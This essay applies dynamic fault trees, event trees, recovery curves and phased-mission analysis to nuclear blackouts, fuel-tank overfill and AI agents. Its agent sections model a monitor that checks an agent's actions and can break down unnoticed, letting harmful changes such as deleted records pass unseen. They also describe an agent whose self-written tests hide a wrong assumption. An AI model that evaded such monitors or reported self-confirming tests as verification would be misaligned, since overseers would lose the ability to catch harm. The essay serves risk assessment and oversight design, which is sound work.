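# Dynamic fault trees and dynamic event trees for AI failures that unfold over time

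## Fault trees, event trees and what they leave out

Fault trees and event trees are diagrams for working out how a complicated system can fail and how likely the failure is. Engineers adopted them in the 1960s and 1970s for missiles, nuclear plants and aircraft, where serious accidents are so rare that their probability has to be estimated from the failures of smaller parts. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its causes, while an event tree works forwards from a first mishap to its possible outcomes. Standard fault trees and event trees are static, meaning that the result depends on which events occur but not on their timing or order. Dynamic fault trees and dynamic event trees are later extensions that account for timing and order.

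Timing matters a good deal for AI agents. An agent here is a language model, together with the software that runs it, that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a company's database. Its trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and observations in one run. An agent may make a mistake at step 12 and build on it for two hundred steps. Whether the mistake does any harm can depend on whether a person intervenes at step 13 or step 300. Static trees don't represent such timing well, but the dynamic methods build on these trees, and the arithmetic is short.

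### Fault trees

In *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, Ruijters and Stoelinga trace the method to Bell Labs, where engineers devised it in the early 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile. The top event in a fault tree diagram is the unwanted outcome under study, and the basic events at the bottom are failures that the analyst does not break down further. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. An OR gate fails if any of its inputs fails, an AND gate fails only if all of them do, and a voting gate fails if at least a set number of them do.

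Their running example is a computer with one bus, one power supply, two processors and three memory units. It fails if it loses the bus, the power supply, both processors, or any two memory units. Each of these combinations is a minimal cut set, meaning a set of basic events that together cause the top event but would not if any one of them were removed. The computer has six minimal cut sets, because the three memory units form three pairs.

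Cut sets are useful even before any probabilities are known. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in NASA's manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, point out that a cut set with one member is a weak link, and that a cut set of identical parts is a warning, because one manufacturing defect could make them all fail together. They also caution that a fault tree covers only one top event and the faults the analyst judged realistic, and that it treats each event as either happening or not.

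To calculate the probability of the top event, the analyst assigns a probability to each basic event and works up the tree. If the inputs to a gate are independent, an AND gate's probability is the product of the input probabilities, and an OR gate's is one minus the probability that none of the input events occurs. For example, three basic events with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 under an AND gate give 0.012. An OR gate that joins this result to another event of probability 0.1 gives 1 − (0.988 × 0.9) = 0.1108.

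The method gives the wrong answer when the same basic event appears in two places. If both inputs to an AND gate are the same event, with probability 0.1, the result should be 0.1, but multiplying them gives 0.01. For larger trees, analysts therefore often compute the probability of each minimal cut set and add them up. The sum is accurate only when failures are rare. If each memory unit fails with probability 0.1, adding the probabilities of the three pairs gives 0.03, close to the true figure of 0.028. But ten independent cut sets of probability 0.1 each add up to 1, while the true probability that at least one occurs is 0.65.

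### Event trees

Event trees come from reactor safety. Britain's atomic energy authority used the idea in 1968, and an American reactor study named it around 1974. The analyst picks an initiating event, such as a fire, and then considers whether each safeguard works, such as the alarm and then the sprinkler. The path splits in two at each safeguard, and each branch finishes in an end state, from "fire out, no damage" to "building lost". The University of Idaho's textbook chapter *Event trees* recommends the method especially for accidents that have to get past several safeguards.

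The probability of a path through an event tree is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on the events before it. Suppose fires start at a rate of 0.01 a year and the alarm fails one time in ten. The sprinkler shares a power supply with the alarm, so it fails one time in five if the alarm failed, but one time in twenty if the alarm worked. The worst path, where both fail, has a frequency of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.0002 a year.

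When a safeguard is itself a complicated machine, analysts use a fault tree to calculate the probability for its branch of the event tree. These combined diagrams are the core of probabilistic risk assessment, the standard way of quantifying accident risk in the nuclear and space industries. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an assessment of the Space Shuttle can have tens of thousands of accident sequences that draw on hundreds of fault trees.

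### Hazard rates and Markov chains

The numbers at the bottom of a fault tree usually come from a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time, or per step, of failing now, given no failure so far. Take a constant hazard rate λ and cut a period t into n short slices. A part survives each slice with probability 1 − λt/n, so it survives all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, and as the slices shrink this tends to e^(−λt). The probability of failure by time t is therefore

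P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

This is the exponential distribution, which describes a part that does not age. After a thousand hours without failure, the part is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first. The formula can also be applied to steps instead of hours. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious error at every step, its chance of at least one in a hundred steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.095, and the exponential formula with λt = 0.1 gives the same number to three decimal places. The formula assumes a constant error rate, and whether real agents have one is an empirical question.

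A Markov chain is another way to describe the same machine. It consists of states ("both processors working", "one processor down") and the probabilities of moving between them, which depend only on the present state. If the past matters, for example because it makes a difference which part failed first, the analyst has to include it in the state, which increases the number of states. Ruijters and Stoelinga turn a tree with only three basic events into a chain of 16 states, whereas recording only which parts had failed would take 8. With twenty parts, there are over a million combinations of working and failed parts, even without recording the order of failures.

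### An agent and its monitor

Suppose an agent works on a company's servers for ten hours while a monitor, a separate program, checks every action and alerts an engineer to anything harmful. The agent may make a harmful change, such as deleting customer records, and the monitor may break down without anyone noticing. If these two events are independent and each has a hazard rate of 0.01 per hour, each has a probability of 1 − e^(−0.01 × 10), or about 0.095, of happening during the job.

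The top event is a harmful change that nobody sees. The obvious fault tree joins the two basic events with an AND gate. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.0091, or about one job in 110.

Two jobs can contain the same two basic events in a different order. In the first, the monitor breaks down in hour two and the agent deletes the records in hour seven, so no alert goes out. In the second, the agent deletes the records in hour two, the engineer gets an alert within seconds, and the monitor breaks down in hour seven, too late to affect those records. Both jobs count towards the 0.0091 because both events occur in each.

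| What happens in the ten hours | Probability | AND gate | Harm passes unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | 0.819 | Not failed | No harm |
| Harmful change only | 0.086 | Not failed | No |
| Monitor breakdown only | 0.086 | Not failed | No harm |
| Monitor breakdown, then harmful change | 0.0091 for both orders together | Failed | Yes |
| Harmful change, then monitor breakdown | (in the row above) | Failed | No |

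The gate itself cannot distinguish the last two rows, whatever inputs we choose. Ruijters and Stoelinga formally define a static fault tree as a function that takes a set of failed basic events and returns "failed" or "not failed", and a set has no order. The figure of 0.0091 is the correct probability that both events occur, but it is too high as the probability of unseen harm, because with equal hazard rates the dangerous order accounts for only half of it.

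An event tree runs from left to right, but that order does not by itself give the right answer. Here the initiating event is the harmful change, with probability 0.095, and the only branch is whether the monitor raises an alert. The "no alert" branch needs the probability that the monitor is already down when the harm occurs. If the analyst instead enters 0.095, the probability that the monitor breaks down at some time in the job, the result is again 0.0091. The analyst can enter the right number, but has to work it out outside the tree.

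Ruijters and Stoelinga describe an oil platform on which a burst pipe causes a spill unless an emergency valve closes. The burst is an initiating event. The stuck valve is an enabling event, which doesn't cause a spill by itself but fails to prevent one. The burst is over quickly, while the valve may have been stuck for months. Most fault trees join the two events with a plain AND gate, which doesn't show these differences.

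### What a static tree omits

Static trees leave out or only partly handle five things: the order of events, elapsed time, standby parts, repair, and feedback from the state of the system.

An analyst can evaluate a static tree for any time limit. Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022), in *BDDs Strike Back*, tested a program that does so for 10,000 time points in one query. The result is a curve that rises over the length of the job. But as they note, the probability of the top event by time t depends only on the probabilities of the basic events by time t. The tree doesn't track how much time has passed between one event and another, so it can't represent a rule such as "the deletion becomes permanent unless the engineer acts within twenty minutes".

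Stamatelatos and colleagues offer a partial solution. They observe that ordinary software returns one total probability, not divided by phase or period. They attribute this limitation to the software, since an analyst can split a basic event into "occurs in interval 1" and "occurs in interval 2" under an OR gate. Splitting events this way also recovers some information about their order. If the agent's job is split into two halves, the single cut set becomes four. The probability that the monitor breaks in the first half and the harm comes in the second is 0.0023. The reverse order has the same probability and is harmless. The remaining 0.0045 belongs to jobs in which both events fall in the same half, so their order is still unknown. Using ten one-hour intervals reduces this undecided part to about a tenth of the total, but turns one cut set into a hundred. The handbook therefore recommends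 special software for large trees, though it also holds that most applications need only a total probability. That seems fair for a job in which harm is equally bad whenever it comes and whoever notices.

Standby parts raise a related difficulty. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a switch that brings in a spare when the main part fails. The spare is useless if the switch breaks before the main part does, but a switch failure after the changeover has no effect. The spare's hazard rate also changes when it comes into use, as a tyre wears faster on the road than in the boot of a car. The same is true for a company that keeps a second monitor idle until the first one breaks. A static tree that models the second monitor as fully in use for ten hours will overstate the chance of losing both.

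An analyst can include repair in a fault tree by giving each basic event a repair rate as well as a hazard rate, as long as each part is repaired independently of the others. The analyst can then compute the probability that each part is down at a particular moment. This works for a monitor that restarts itself after twenty minutes on average, but not for one that an engineer restarts only after a customer complains about missing records, because that repair depends on the other event in the tree. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) calls the method's means of representing dynamic failure and repair "very limited". That description is about right for agents, though harsh for simple cases.

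Leaving out feedback is more dangerous than leaving out order, because it can make the static tree too optimistic, whereas ignoring order made it too pessimistic in this example. A fault tree can't contain loops, so the analyst has to cut any that exist in the real system. The AND-gate calculation also assumed that the agent's hazard rate is the same whether or not the monitor is running. But the rate might rise tenfold once the monitor is down, perhaps because the monitor's alerts had been steering the agent away from trouble. The probability of unseen harm would then be about 0.034, nearly four times the static figure, even though the diagram would be the same.

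Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, make a broader criticism. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, then combine those rates. A modern neural network can't be divided up this way, its behaviour changes with fine-tuning and new releases, and it can fail in ways that nobody included in the diagram beforehand. They describe a "time-varying failure surface", whereas the older methods use a fixed list of component failures. Dynamic trees might address the part of this criticism that concerns timing, but gates that account for the order of events don't help with basic events that are missing from the diagram.

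They still keep probabilistic risk assessment, but where there is little history they ask for estimates in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Halving 0.0091 to correct for the order of events doesn't change its band, since both figures lie between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The feedback in the tenfold case moves the estimate up a band.

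## Recovery times and mission phases in early risk studies, 1970s and 1980s

Before dynamic trees existed, analysts accounted for time in static trees by solving the time-dependent part of the problem separately and entering the result as an ordinary probability. In the 1970s and 1980s they did this mainly to estimate how likely people were to restore a lost function before its absence caused damage, and how likely a machine was to complete a mission whose stages had different requirements.

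Much of the work on recovery began with nuclear plants. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the forerunner of later nuclear risk assessments, drew such harsh criticism that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) disavowed its executive summary. A major reactor accident later restored the study's reputation, according to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Power cuts then became a leading concern. A reactor needs electricity for cooling even after it shuts down. This normally comes from the grid, with diesel generators as backup. If both fail, the plant is in a station blackout and depends on batteries and steam-driven pumps until someone restores the supply. The NRC began a programme on the problem in 1980, and in 1988 it required every plant to be able to withstand a blackout for a specified time. According to NRC's *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (2005),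 the loss of all alternating-current power accounts for more than 70 per cent of the total risk at some plants.

### The race against a deadline

A nonrecovery curve, N(t), gives the probability that nobody has restored a lost function t hours after its loss. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0. If restoration times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 2 hours, then N(t) = e^(−t/2), which is 0.61 after one hour, 0.37 after two and 0.14 after four.

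Suppose the plant's batteries last exactly 4 hours and the core is damaged when they run out. The chance of damage is then N(4) = e^(−2) = 0.135. An analyst can write this number on the "power not restored in time" branch of an event tree, and the tree stays static.

Usually the deadline is uncertain as well. Let f(t) be its probability density, so that the deadline falls in a short slice of time dt with probability f(t)dt. The plant loses the race in that slice if the deadline falls there and the power is still off. If the two times are independent, this has probability f(t)N(t)dt, and adding up all the slices gives

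P(loss) = ∫₀^∞ f(t) N(t) dt.

For a battery whose life is exponentially distributed with a mean of 4 hours, f(t) = ¼e^(−t/4). The integral becomes ∫₀^∞ ¼e^(−3t/4) dt, which is 1/3, or 0.333.

The average battery life is the same in both cases, but the chance of damage is about two and a half times as high in the second because the nonrecovery curve drops steeply and then flattens. A battery that runs out two hours early therefore adds more risk than one that lasts two hours longer removes. N(2) is 0.37 and N(6) is 0.05, so their average is 0.21, well above 0.135. More than three-quarters of the 0.333 comes from batteries that run out within the first two hours. An analyst who enters only the average deadline will underestimate the risk whenever the nonrecovery curve has this shape and the deadline varies.

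Ordinary static models can also overestimate risk. Kim (2023), in *Comparison of event tree/fault tree and convolution approaches in calculating station blackout*, analyzes a plant whose main emergency generators have failed to start. The plant still has one backup diesel generator and a steam-driven pump that needs a 4-hour battery. The core suffers damage an hour after both are lost, and the analysis covers 24 hours. The static event tree and fault tree put the probability of core damage at 0.0163. Integrals of the kind above give 0.0095, and a simulation of 100 million blackouts matches that result.

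Much of the gap comes from cases in which the backup generator starts but breaks down later. If it breaks down in hour 15, the crew repairing the grid connection has those 15 hours plus the battery's four and the final one. The static model counts only the last five, as if the generator had never started. It also assumes that the pump can run for the full 24 hours, although the battery can support it for only four, which helps make the sequences in which the pump breaks down about nine times too likely. The error grows with the length of the period under study. For a very long period, the static figure rises to 0.60 because every machine eventually breaks down, while the integral levels off at 0.0115 because the crew has almost certainly restored power by then.

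Even in this example, the static model puts one of the six accident sequences slightly too low, at 0.0060 instead of 0.0069. Knudsen, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *Convolution correction factor adjustments on static PRA models for event assessment*, also warn that static results can be too high or too low. They describe a correction in SAPHIRE, the NRC's risk assessment software. The program calculates the exact probability for a cut set, divides it by the static one, and multiplies the cut set by the ratio. For Kim's totals, the ratio would be about 0.59. The program has to recalculate this factor whenever a part is out of order or running badly, because a factor calculated for a healthy plant can make the answer too high or too low.

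Cavaluzzi (2015), in *Time-Based Risk-Informed Safety Margins*, used a nonrecovery integral to evaluate adding a third diesel generator to a plant with two. For 24-hour outages, the third generator cut the chance of failure to about a third. But this result depended heavily on the model of outage duration, and the integral treats duration as independent of when the generators fail. A hurricane could violate this assumption by flooding the generators and blocking the roads that repair crews need.

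### Where the curves come from

Most of the curves for power cuts come from records of past cuts. *Modeling Time to Recovery and Initiating Event Frequency for Loss of Off-Site* (Iman and Hora, 1988) lists 63 cuts at American nuclear plants, which lasted from a few seconds to almost nine hours. The mean was 1.21 hours, but half were over within 26 minutes.

Iman and Hora found that an exponential curve, the convenient choice, fits these data badly. With a mean of 1.21 hours, it puts the chance of an outage longer than four hours at 0.037, but six of the 63 outages (0.095) lasted that long. A Weibull curve, which allows the repair rate to change with time, raises the estimate to 0.070. The underlying problem is that the data mix different kinds of outage. The 43 that began with a fault at the plant lasted 0.65 hours on average, while the seven caused by severe weather lasted 4.6. Iman and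 Hora therefore fit a curve to each kind and combine them, with weights that an analyst can adjust for a stormy site. Long outages matter most for a plant with a four-hour battery, and the data include very few of them.

What counts as recovery in the records is also debatable. Staff may delay reconnecting the grid because the emergency generators are running well and they have more urgent work. NRC's analysts therefore based their curves on estimates of when staff could have restored power to the safety equipment if necessary. Those times are the right ones for a risk assessment, but estimating them takes some judgement. Idaho National Laboratory has kept the figures up to date. Its edition with data to 2022 uses restoration times from 1997 onwards but outage frequencies from only the latest fifteen years.

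When recovery depends on a person noticing a problem and choosing a response, analysts use a time-reliability curve, which gives the probability that the person has not yet acted at a given time. In *Foundations for a time reliability correlation system to quantify human reliability*, Dougherty and Fragola (1988) based their curve on simulator data. They modeled the response time as the product of two lognormal quantities, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. One describes the variation in successful response times, and the other allows for uncertainty in the model.

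The allowance matters most for long deadlines. Take an engineer who responds to an alert in 10 minutes at the median, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in the logarithm of the time. The chance that she has not acted after 20 minutes is 0.19, and after an hour it is 0.013. Now add model uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.6 in the logarithm. The 20-minute figure rises modestly to 0.24, but the one-hour figure nearly triples, to 0.037. (These inputs are invented.)

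*A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) compared timings from a full-scale plant simulator with the predictions of the human cognitive reliability model, another method for predicting response times. The timings agreed with the model's basic framework, but the predictions were very sensitive to the type of behaviour the analyst selected, such as following a familiar rule or working out the problem from scratch. Two competent analysts could therefore choose different types and get quite different curves for the same crew.

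### Repair in a Markov chain

A Markov chain can include recovery as a transition back to a working state. Suppose a chain has three states: power on, blackout and core damage. From blackout, it moves to core damage at a rate of 0.25 per hour (a mean battery life of 4 hours) and back to power on at a rate of 0.5 per hour (a mean restoration time of 2 hours). The probability that core damage occurs before power is restored is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or 0.333, which matches the result from the integral.

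An event tree would represent the same recovery as a branch with a fixed probability of 0.667. If the plant installs batteries that last twice as long on average, people have longer to make the repair, and the chance of damage in the chain falls to 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.5), or 0.2. The event tree's branch probability stays at 0.667 until somebody recalculates it. The chain also returns to the working state after a repair, so it can represent further blackouts. With the original batteries, the chance of damage at least once in three blackouts is 1 − (2/3)³, or 0.70. An event tree normally follows a single blackout to its end state.

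A constant rate for a repair transition means that an outage that has already lasted eight hours is as likely to end in the next hour as one that has just begun. The outages in Iman and Hora's list do not fit this pattern. Of the 63 outages, 44 ended within an hour, but of the six that lasted more than four hours, only two ended by the fifth. An analyst can fit the data better by splitting the blackout state into "blackout from a plant fault" and "blackout from a storm", each with its own repair rate.

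A fixed deadline is also awkward to model, because a single transition at a constant rate can only represent an exponentially distributed battery life. The usual workaround is to make the battery pass through several stages in turn. With the same mean life of 4 hours, the chance of damage is 0.16 with ten stages and 0.14 with fifty, close to the 0.135 for a battery that lasts exactly 4 hours. However, the fifty-stage version needs fifty states for the blackout alone.

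### Missions with several phases

A phased mission is a task made of successive stages with different requirements for success. The standard example is a space voyage, but Esary and Ziehms (1975), in *Reliability Analysis of Phased Missions*, also use a fire at a small chemical factory. To get everyone out, the fire department needs either its main engine or a light truck together with the factory's sprinklers. To contain the fire, it needs the factory's special apparatus for chemical fires, either vehicle, and water from a hydrant or a tanker. A broken hydrant therefore doesn't affect the evacuation, but it may later prevent the department from containing the fire if no tanker is available.

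Multiplying the reliabilities of the individual phases, the obvious way to analyse such a mission, gives the wrong result. Esary and Ziehms show why with a two-part machine. Each part has a 0.1 chance of failing in each phase if it was working when the phase began. The machine needs at least one working part in phase one and both in phase two.

If both phases start with working parts, the reliability of phase one is 1 − 0.1², or 0.99, and that of phase two is 0.9², or 0.81. The product is 0.80. But the mission succeeds only if both parts survive both phases, and the probability of that is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. The product is too high because it treats a part that failed in phase one as working again at the start of phase two. In 18 per cent of missions, exactly one part fails in phase one. These missions pass phase one and are certain to fail phase two, but the multiplication counts them as having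 an 81 per cent chance of success. The resulting error is 0.18 × 0.81, or 0.146, which is the difference between the two answers before rounding.

Multiplying 0.99 by 0.656, the true probability that both parts are working at the end of phase two, also gives the wrong answer. The result is 0.650, which is slightly too low because this method counts some phase-one failures twice.

Esary and Ziehms turn the mission into one static tree. They replace each part in phase two with two imaginary parts, one that has to survive phase one and one that has to survive phase two, and they use the same imaginary parts wherever the real part appears. In a fault tree, "pump failed in phase three" becomes an OR gate over "failed during phase one", "failed during phase two" and "failed during phase three". The mission succeeds only if every phase succeeds. Ordinary software can solve the resulting tree if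 it handles repeated events correctly. The tree is larger, though, because the six pieces of firefighting equipment and three phases can produce up to eighteen imaginary parts.

The method requires that parts fail independently and that nobody repairs them during the mission. A system that fails in one phase may be able to work again in a later phase with different requirements, but Esary and Ziehms see no difficulty in this because the first failure already ends the mission. A single failed part working again would be a much more serious problem, which their assumptions rule out. Bell (1975), in *Multi-phase-mission reliability of maintained systems*, extended the analysis to maintained equipment. Burdick, Fussell and colleagues (1977), in *Phased Mission Analysis*, applied exact and approximate methods to the emergency cooling system of a boiling-water reactor, assuming no repair, and found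 that the approximate answers agreed well with the exact ones.

Somani and Trivedi (1993), in *Phased-Mission System Analysis Using Boolean Algebraic Methods*, use the term "latent failures" for faults that are harmless when they occur but will cause failure in a later phase. They count such a fault as a failure from the moment it occurs, because the mission is bound to fail when it reaches the later phase. In some cases this makes a phased analysis almost unnecessary. For example, an aircraft doesn't need its landing gear while cruising, but it has to land eventually, so an analyst who counts a gear failure during the cruise as an immediate failure gets nearly the right total.

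### An agent task in four stages

A wrong assumption in an AI agent's plan can be a latent failure of this kind. Suppose a shop asks an agent to update its billing program. The agent plans the work, writes the code, checks it and releases it. While planning, it wrongly assumes that all prices in the database include tax. The code runs without errors, and it passes the tests because the agent wrote them on the same assumption. Nothing goes wrong until the program sends bills to customers.

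The numbers below are made up, and the third column gives the chance of success for a stage that starts from sound work.

| Stage | Requirement | Chance of success | Effect of the wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A complete plan | 1.00 | None |
| Execution | Code that runs | 0.95 | None |
| Checking | Tests that pass | 0.97 | None |
| Release | Correct bills | 0.98 | Certain failure |

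Multiplying the four chances gives 0.90. If the agent makes a wrong assumption in one plan out of ten and nobody corrects it, the true chance of success is 0.90 × 0.9, or 0.81. The chance of failure is then 0.19, nearly twice the 0.10 calculated from the stage scores. Testing each stage more thoroughly wouldn't reveal this, because each stage meets its own requirement. The remedy that follows from Somani and Trivedi's treatment is to judge the plan by what the release will need, and to count the wrong tax assumption as a failure as soon as the agent makes it.

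That would be too strict if somebody might notice the mistake in time. Suppose a reviewer reads the plan, and the time she takes to find and correct a wrong assumption is exponentially distributed with a mean of two days. The release is now the deadline, and the earlier arithmetic applies with days in place of hours. If the company always releases on day four, 13.5 per cent of the wrong assumptions remain uncorrected, and the task succeeds 89 per cent of the time. If it releases whenever the agent finishes, and the finishing time is exponentially distributed with a mean of four days, a third remain uncorrected and the task succeeds 87 per cent of the time. The fixed release date helps because it prevents very early releases, which leave the reviewer little time.

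The obvious sources for the reviewer's curve would be measured recovery times in agent runs and detection times in AI incidents. These may share the flaw in the power records, since people sometimes take longer than they need.

The phased method also requires clear boundaries between stages, and agents' work often lacks them. An agent may write some code, run a test, change the plan and go back to coding, all within a few minutes. But Somani and Trivedi allow phases of random length, and they describe earlier work with a Markov chain in which the change of phase can depend on the state of the system. Such a chain could include a return from checking to planning, though it would need many more states.

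Requirements are harder to list in advance. In the factory example, the safety engineer and the fire chief can list what each stage needs before any fire starts. An agent may choose its method during the run, so what the execution stage needs depends on a plan that doesn't exist when the analyst draws the tree. The tax assumption is harmless if the agent only changes the layout of the bills, but disastrous if it recalculates the totals. The method is therefore most useful where the company itself sets both the stage boundary and the requirement, such as a rule that nobody releases a billing change until its output matches last month's bills. Between such points, the analyst may have no list of the stages or of what has to work.

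## Event trees generated by a simulator, from the 1980s

To build a dynamic event tree, an analyst doesn't have to list the possible sequences in advance. The analyst supplies a simulator of the system and rules for where uncertainty comes in, and a program finds the sequences by running the simulator repeatedly. It works as follows:

1. Start the simulator from an initial state, with probability 1.
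2. Run it until a branching condition holds, such as "the tank has reached the level at which the valve should close".
3. Save the complete state of the simulation at that moment.
4. Start one copy from the saved state for each possible outcome, and multiply the copy's probability by the probability of that outcome.
5. Continue each copy in the same way, splitting it again whenever another condition holds, until it reaches an end state or a time limit.
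6. Add up the probabilities of all the copies that ended with the same outcome.

If the program saves the state, it doesn't have to repeat the beginning that scenarios share. The saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as a half-closed valve or the minutes since an alarm went off. The probabilities of all the end states should add up to 1, which is a quick check for mistakes.

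In a static event tree, the analyst decides beforehand which safeguards to consider and in what order. In a dynamic event tree, the simulation determines the order, which can differ between branches, and a safeguard that is never called on causes no split. The analyst still has to decide what can go wrong, because a failure left out of the simulator will not appear in any branch. Someone also has to check the simulator against the real system.

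### A tank that may overflow

Suppose a ship is pumping fuel into a storage tank. The inlet valve should close when the fuel reaches a set level, but it fails to close with probability 0.01. If it does fail, an operator stops the flow after 5, 10 or 20 minutes, or never, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. These probabilities are invented, but the filling rate comes from a worked example in a British report, the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. In that example, a large tank takes in up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, and its level rises by 4 centimetres a minute.

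The simulator needs only the level, the position of the valve and a clock. The program runs it until the valve should close, then makes two copies, one with a closed valve and one with a stuck valve. It then splits the stuck-valve copy into four, one for each possible response by the operator. The tank overflows after 15 minutes if it has 60 centimetres of room above the set level, and after 8 minutes if it has 32.

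| Branch | Probability | Rise before the operator acts | Overflow after 15 minutes | Overflow after 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve closes | 0.99 | None | Safe | Safe |
| Valve sticks, operator acts after 5 minutes | 0.005 | 20 cm | Safe | Safe |
| Valve sticks, operator acts after 10 minutes | 0.003 | 40 cm | Safe | Overflow |
| Valve sticks, operator acts after 20 minutes | 0.0015 | 80 cm, if there were room | Overflow | Overflow |
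| Valve sticks, operator never acts | 0.0005 | No limit | Overflow | Overflow |
| **Total probability of overflow** | | | **0.002** | **0.005** |

Both tanks have the same branches with the same probabilities, and only the simulated level determines which branches end in failure. A static event tree would have one branch for "operator acts in time", and the analyst would have to work out separately that its probability is 0.8 for the first tank and 0.5 for the second.

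In practice, analysts may not do this. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies that British fuel storage companies had submitted to the safety regulator. The companies' method multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each safeguard, much like a single path through an event tree. The studies usually gave the operator's response to an alarm a failure probability of 0.1, copied from a standard without supporting evidence. With that number, both tanks in the example would have an overflow probability of 0.001.

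The leadership group's guidance is better than this practice. It tells analysts to work out the time between the alarm and the point of no return, and to check that the operator can notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out in that time. It sets 0.1 as the lowest permissible failure probability for an ordinary alarm and allows a higher one if the operator is short of time. An analyst who followed this guidance could get the right answer for either tank from a static tree.

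If a tank fills at a steady rate, an analyst can calculate the probability of overflow without a simulator. The deadline is the room divided by the filling rate, and the overflow probability is 0.01 times the nonrecovery curve at that deadline. A simulator becomes useful when events during the accident move the deadline. Suppose the ship's crew halve the pumping rate at minute 5 in the tank with 32 centimetres of room. The level has risen by 20 centimetres, and the remaining 12 now take six minutes to fill instead of three. The tank overflows at minute 11, so an operator who acts at minute 10 is in time, and the probability of overflow falls from 0.005 to 0.002. The analyst only has to include the pumping rate in the simulator, and doesn't have to foresee which of the operator's responses will be in time because of the slower pumping.

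### Dependence without a simulator

Some failures of static trees have a simpler remedy. Chambers and colleagues found that many of the studies treated safeguards as independent without showing that they were, though the same level gauge often appeared to serve more than one. Suppose the tank with 60 centimetres of room also has an automatic trip, which closes a second valve when the fuel gets too high. The operator and the trip rely on the same gauge, which is stuck with probability 0.02. If the gauge works, the operator is too late with probability 0.2 and the trip fails with probability 0.1. If it is stuck, both fail.

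The operator fails with probability 0.216 and the trip with probability 0.118, and multiplying these gives 0.025. The true probability that both fail is (0.98 × 0.2 × 0.1) + 0.02, or 0.040, which is more than 50% higher.

A dynamic event tree would get this right, because a copy with a stuck gauge keeps it stuck for the rest of the run. But Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, get the same kind of result with ordinary fault trees and event trees. They identify the events that depend on each other, calculate the probability of each combination, and put these joint probabilities into the tree. When two fault trees share a part, they solve both trees for each state of that part and combine the answers, as in the gauge calculation. For more complicated dependencies, such as a pump that fails sooner when it takes over another pump's load, they build a separate model,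 such as a Markov chain, of only the parts involved.

The usual alternative is to make cautious assumptions and hope they cover whatever the tree leaves out. Tolo and Andrews object that nobody then knows how cautious the result is, or whether it is cautious at all. Their method seems better when the analyst can identify the dependencies in advance and describe them with a few states. It is less suitable when the dependence runs through a quantity such as the fuel level, which many events raise or lower by different amounts, because the small model then has to simulate that quantity.

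### When to branch

The tank program set the operator's delay as soon as the valve stuck. It could instead have split the run at each time the operator might act. The operator acts at minute 5 with probability 0.5. If not, the probability of acting at minute 10 is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If the operator doesn't act then either, the probability of acting at minute 20 is 0.15/0.2, or 0.75. The final probabilities are the same, but the tank that overflows after 8 minutes never reaches the later splits, which saves some computation.

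Branching on demand means splitting only when the simulated system needs a safeguard to act. The leadership group's example has a trip set 8 centimetres below the overfill level, which allows two minutes to stop the flow. Suppose the trip has its own gauge and fails one time in ten. In the tank with 60 centimetres of room, the fuel would reach the trip at minute 13. An operator with a 5-minute or 10-minute delay stops the flow before then, so the program splits on the trip only in the remaining 20 per cent of stuck-valve cases. The overflow probability is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.0002.

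With 32 centimetres of room, the fuel reaches the trip at minute 6, before an operator with a 10-minute delay has acted. Half of the stuck-valve cases now depend on the trip, and the overflow probability is 0.0005. An analyst drawing a static tree with the operator first and the trip second would have to notice that the order has changed for the 10-minute operator and redraw the tree.

Branching at fixed intervals is simpler to program, since the program only checks every few minutes whether anything uncertain has happened. But the length of the interval affects the result. If the program checks every five minutes, it records an operator who acts at minute 7 as acting at minute 10. It then counts the tank that would overflow after 8 minutes as overflowing, even though the operator acted in time. Shorter intervals reduce this error but add splits, and the number of branches can grow very fast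 when several things are uncertain at once.

The simulator's time step can cause a similar error even if the program branches on demand. If a level rises steadily, the program detects that it has crossed a mark at most one step late. But a level that moves up and down at random may cross the mark and fall back between two steps, so the program misses the crossing entirely. Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021) point out in *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* that the resulting bias is hard to quantify. For a broad class of random processes, they remove it by simulating an envelope around the path and narrowing it until they can tell whether the path crossed the mark.

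### Turning delays into a few values

A program that splits on the operator's delay needs a short list of values, here 5, 10 and 20 minutes, although real operators also act at other times. The choice of values can matter more than it appears to. In the leadership group's second example, the normal fill level is 48 centimetres below the overfill level, which gives 12 minutes. Having three fewer minutes must make some difference, but the tree gives this tank the same overflow probability as the tank with 15 minutes, 0.002, because no delay on the list lies between 12 and 15 minutes.

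Analysts have standard methods for choosing the values. Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, describe one that uses the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, with weights of 0.185, 0.630 and 0.185. In the earlier recovery example, the engineer's response times are lognormal with a median of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the logarithm, so the three values are 2.7, 10 and 37 minutes. Their weighted average is 13.7 minutes, very close to the true average of 13.8. But they give a probability of 0.185 for a response later than 15 minutes, when the true figure is 0.306, so a method that estimates averages very well can still be poor for deadlines.

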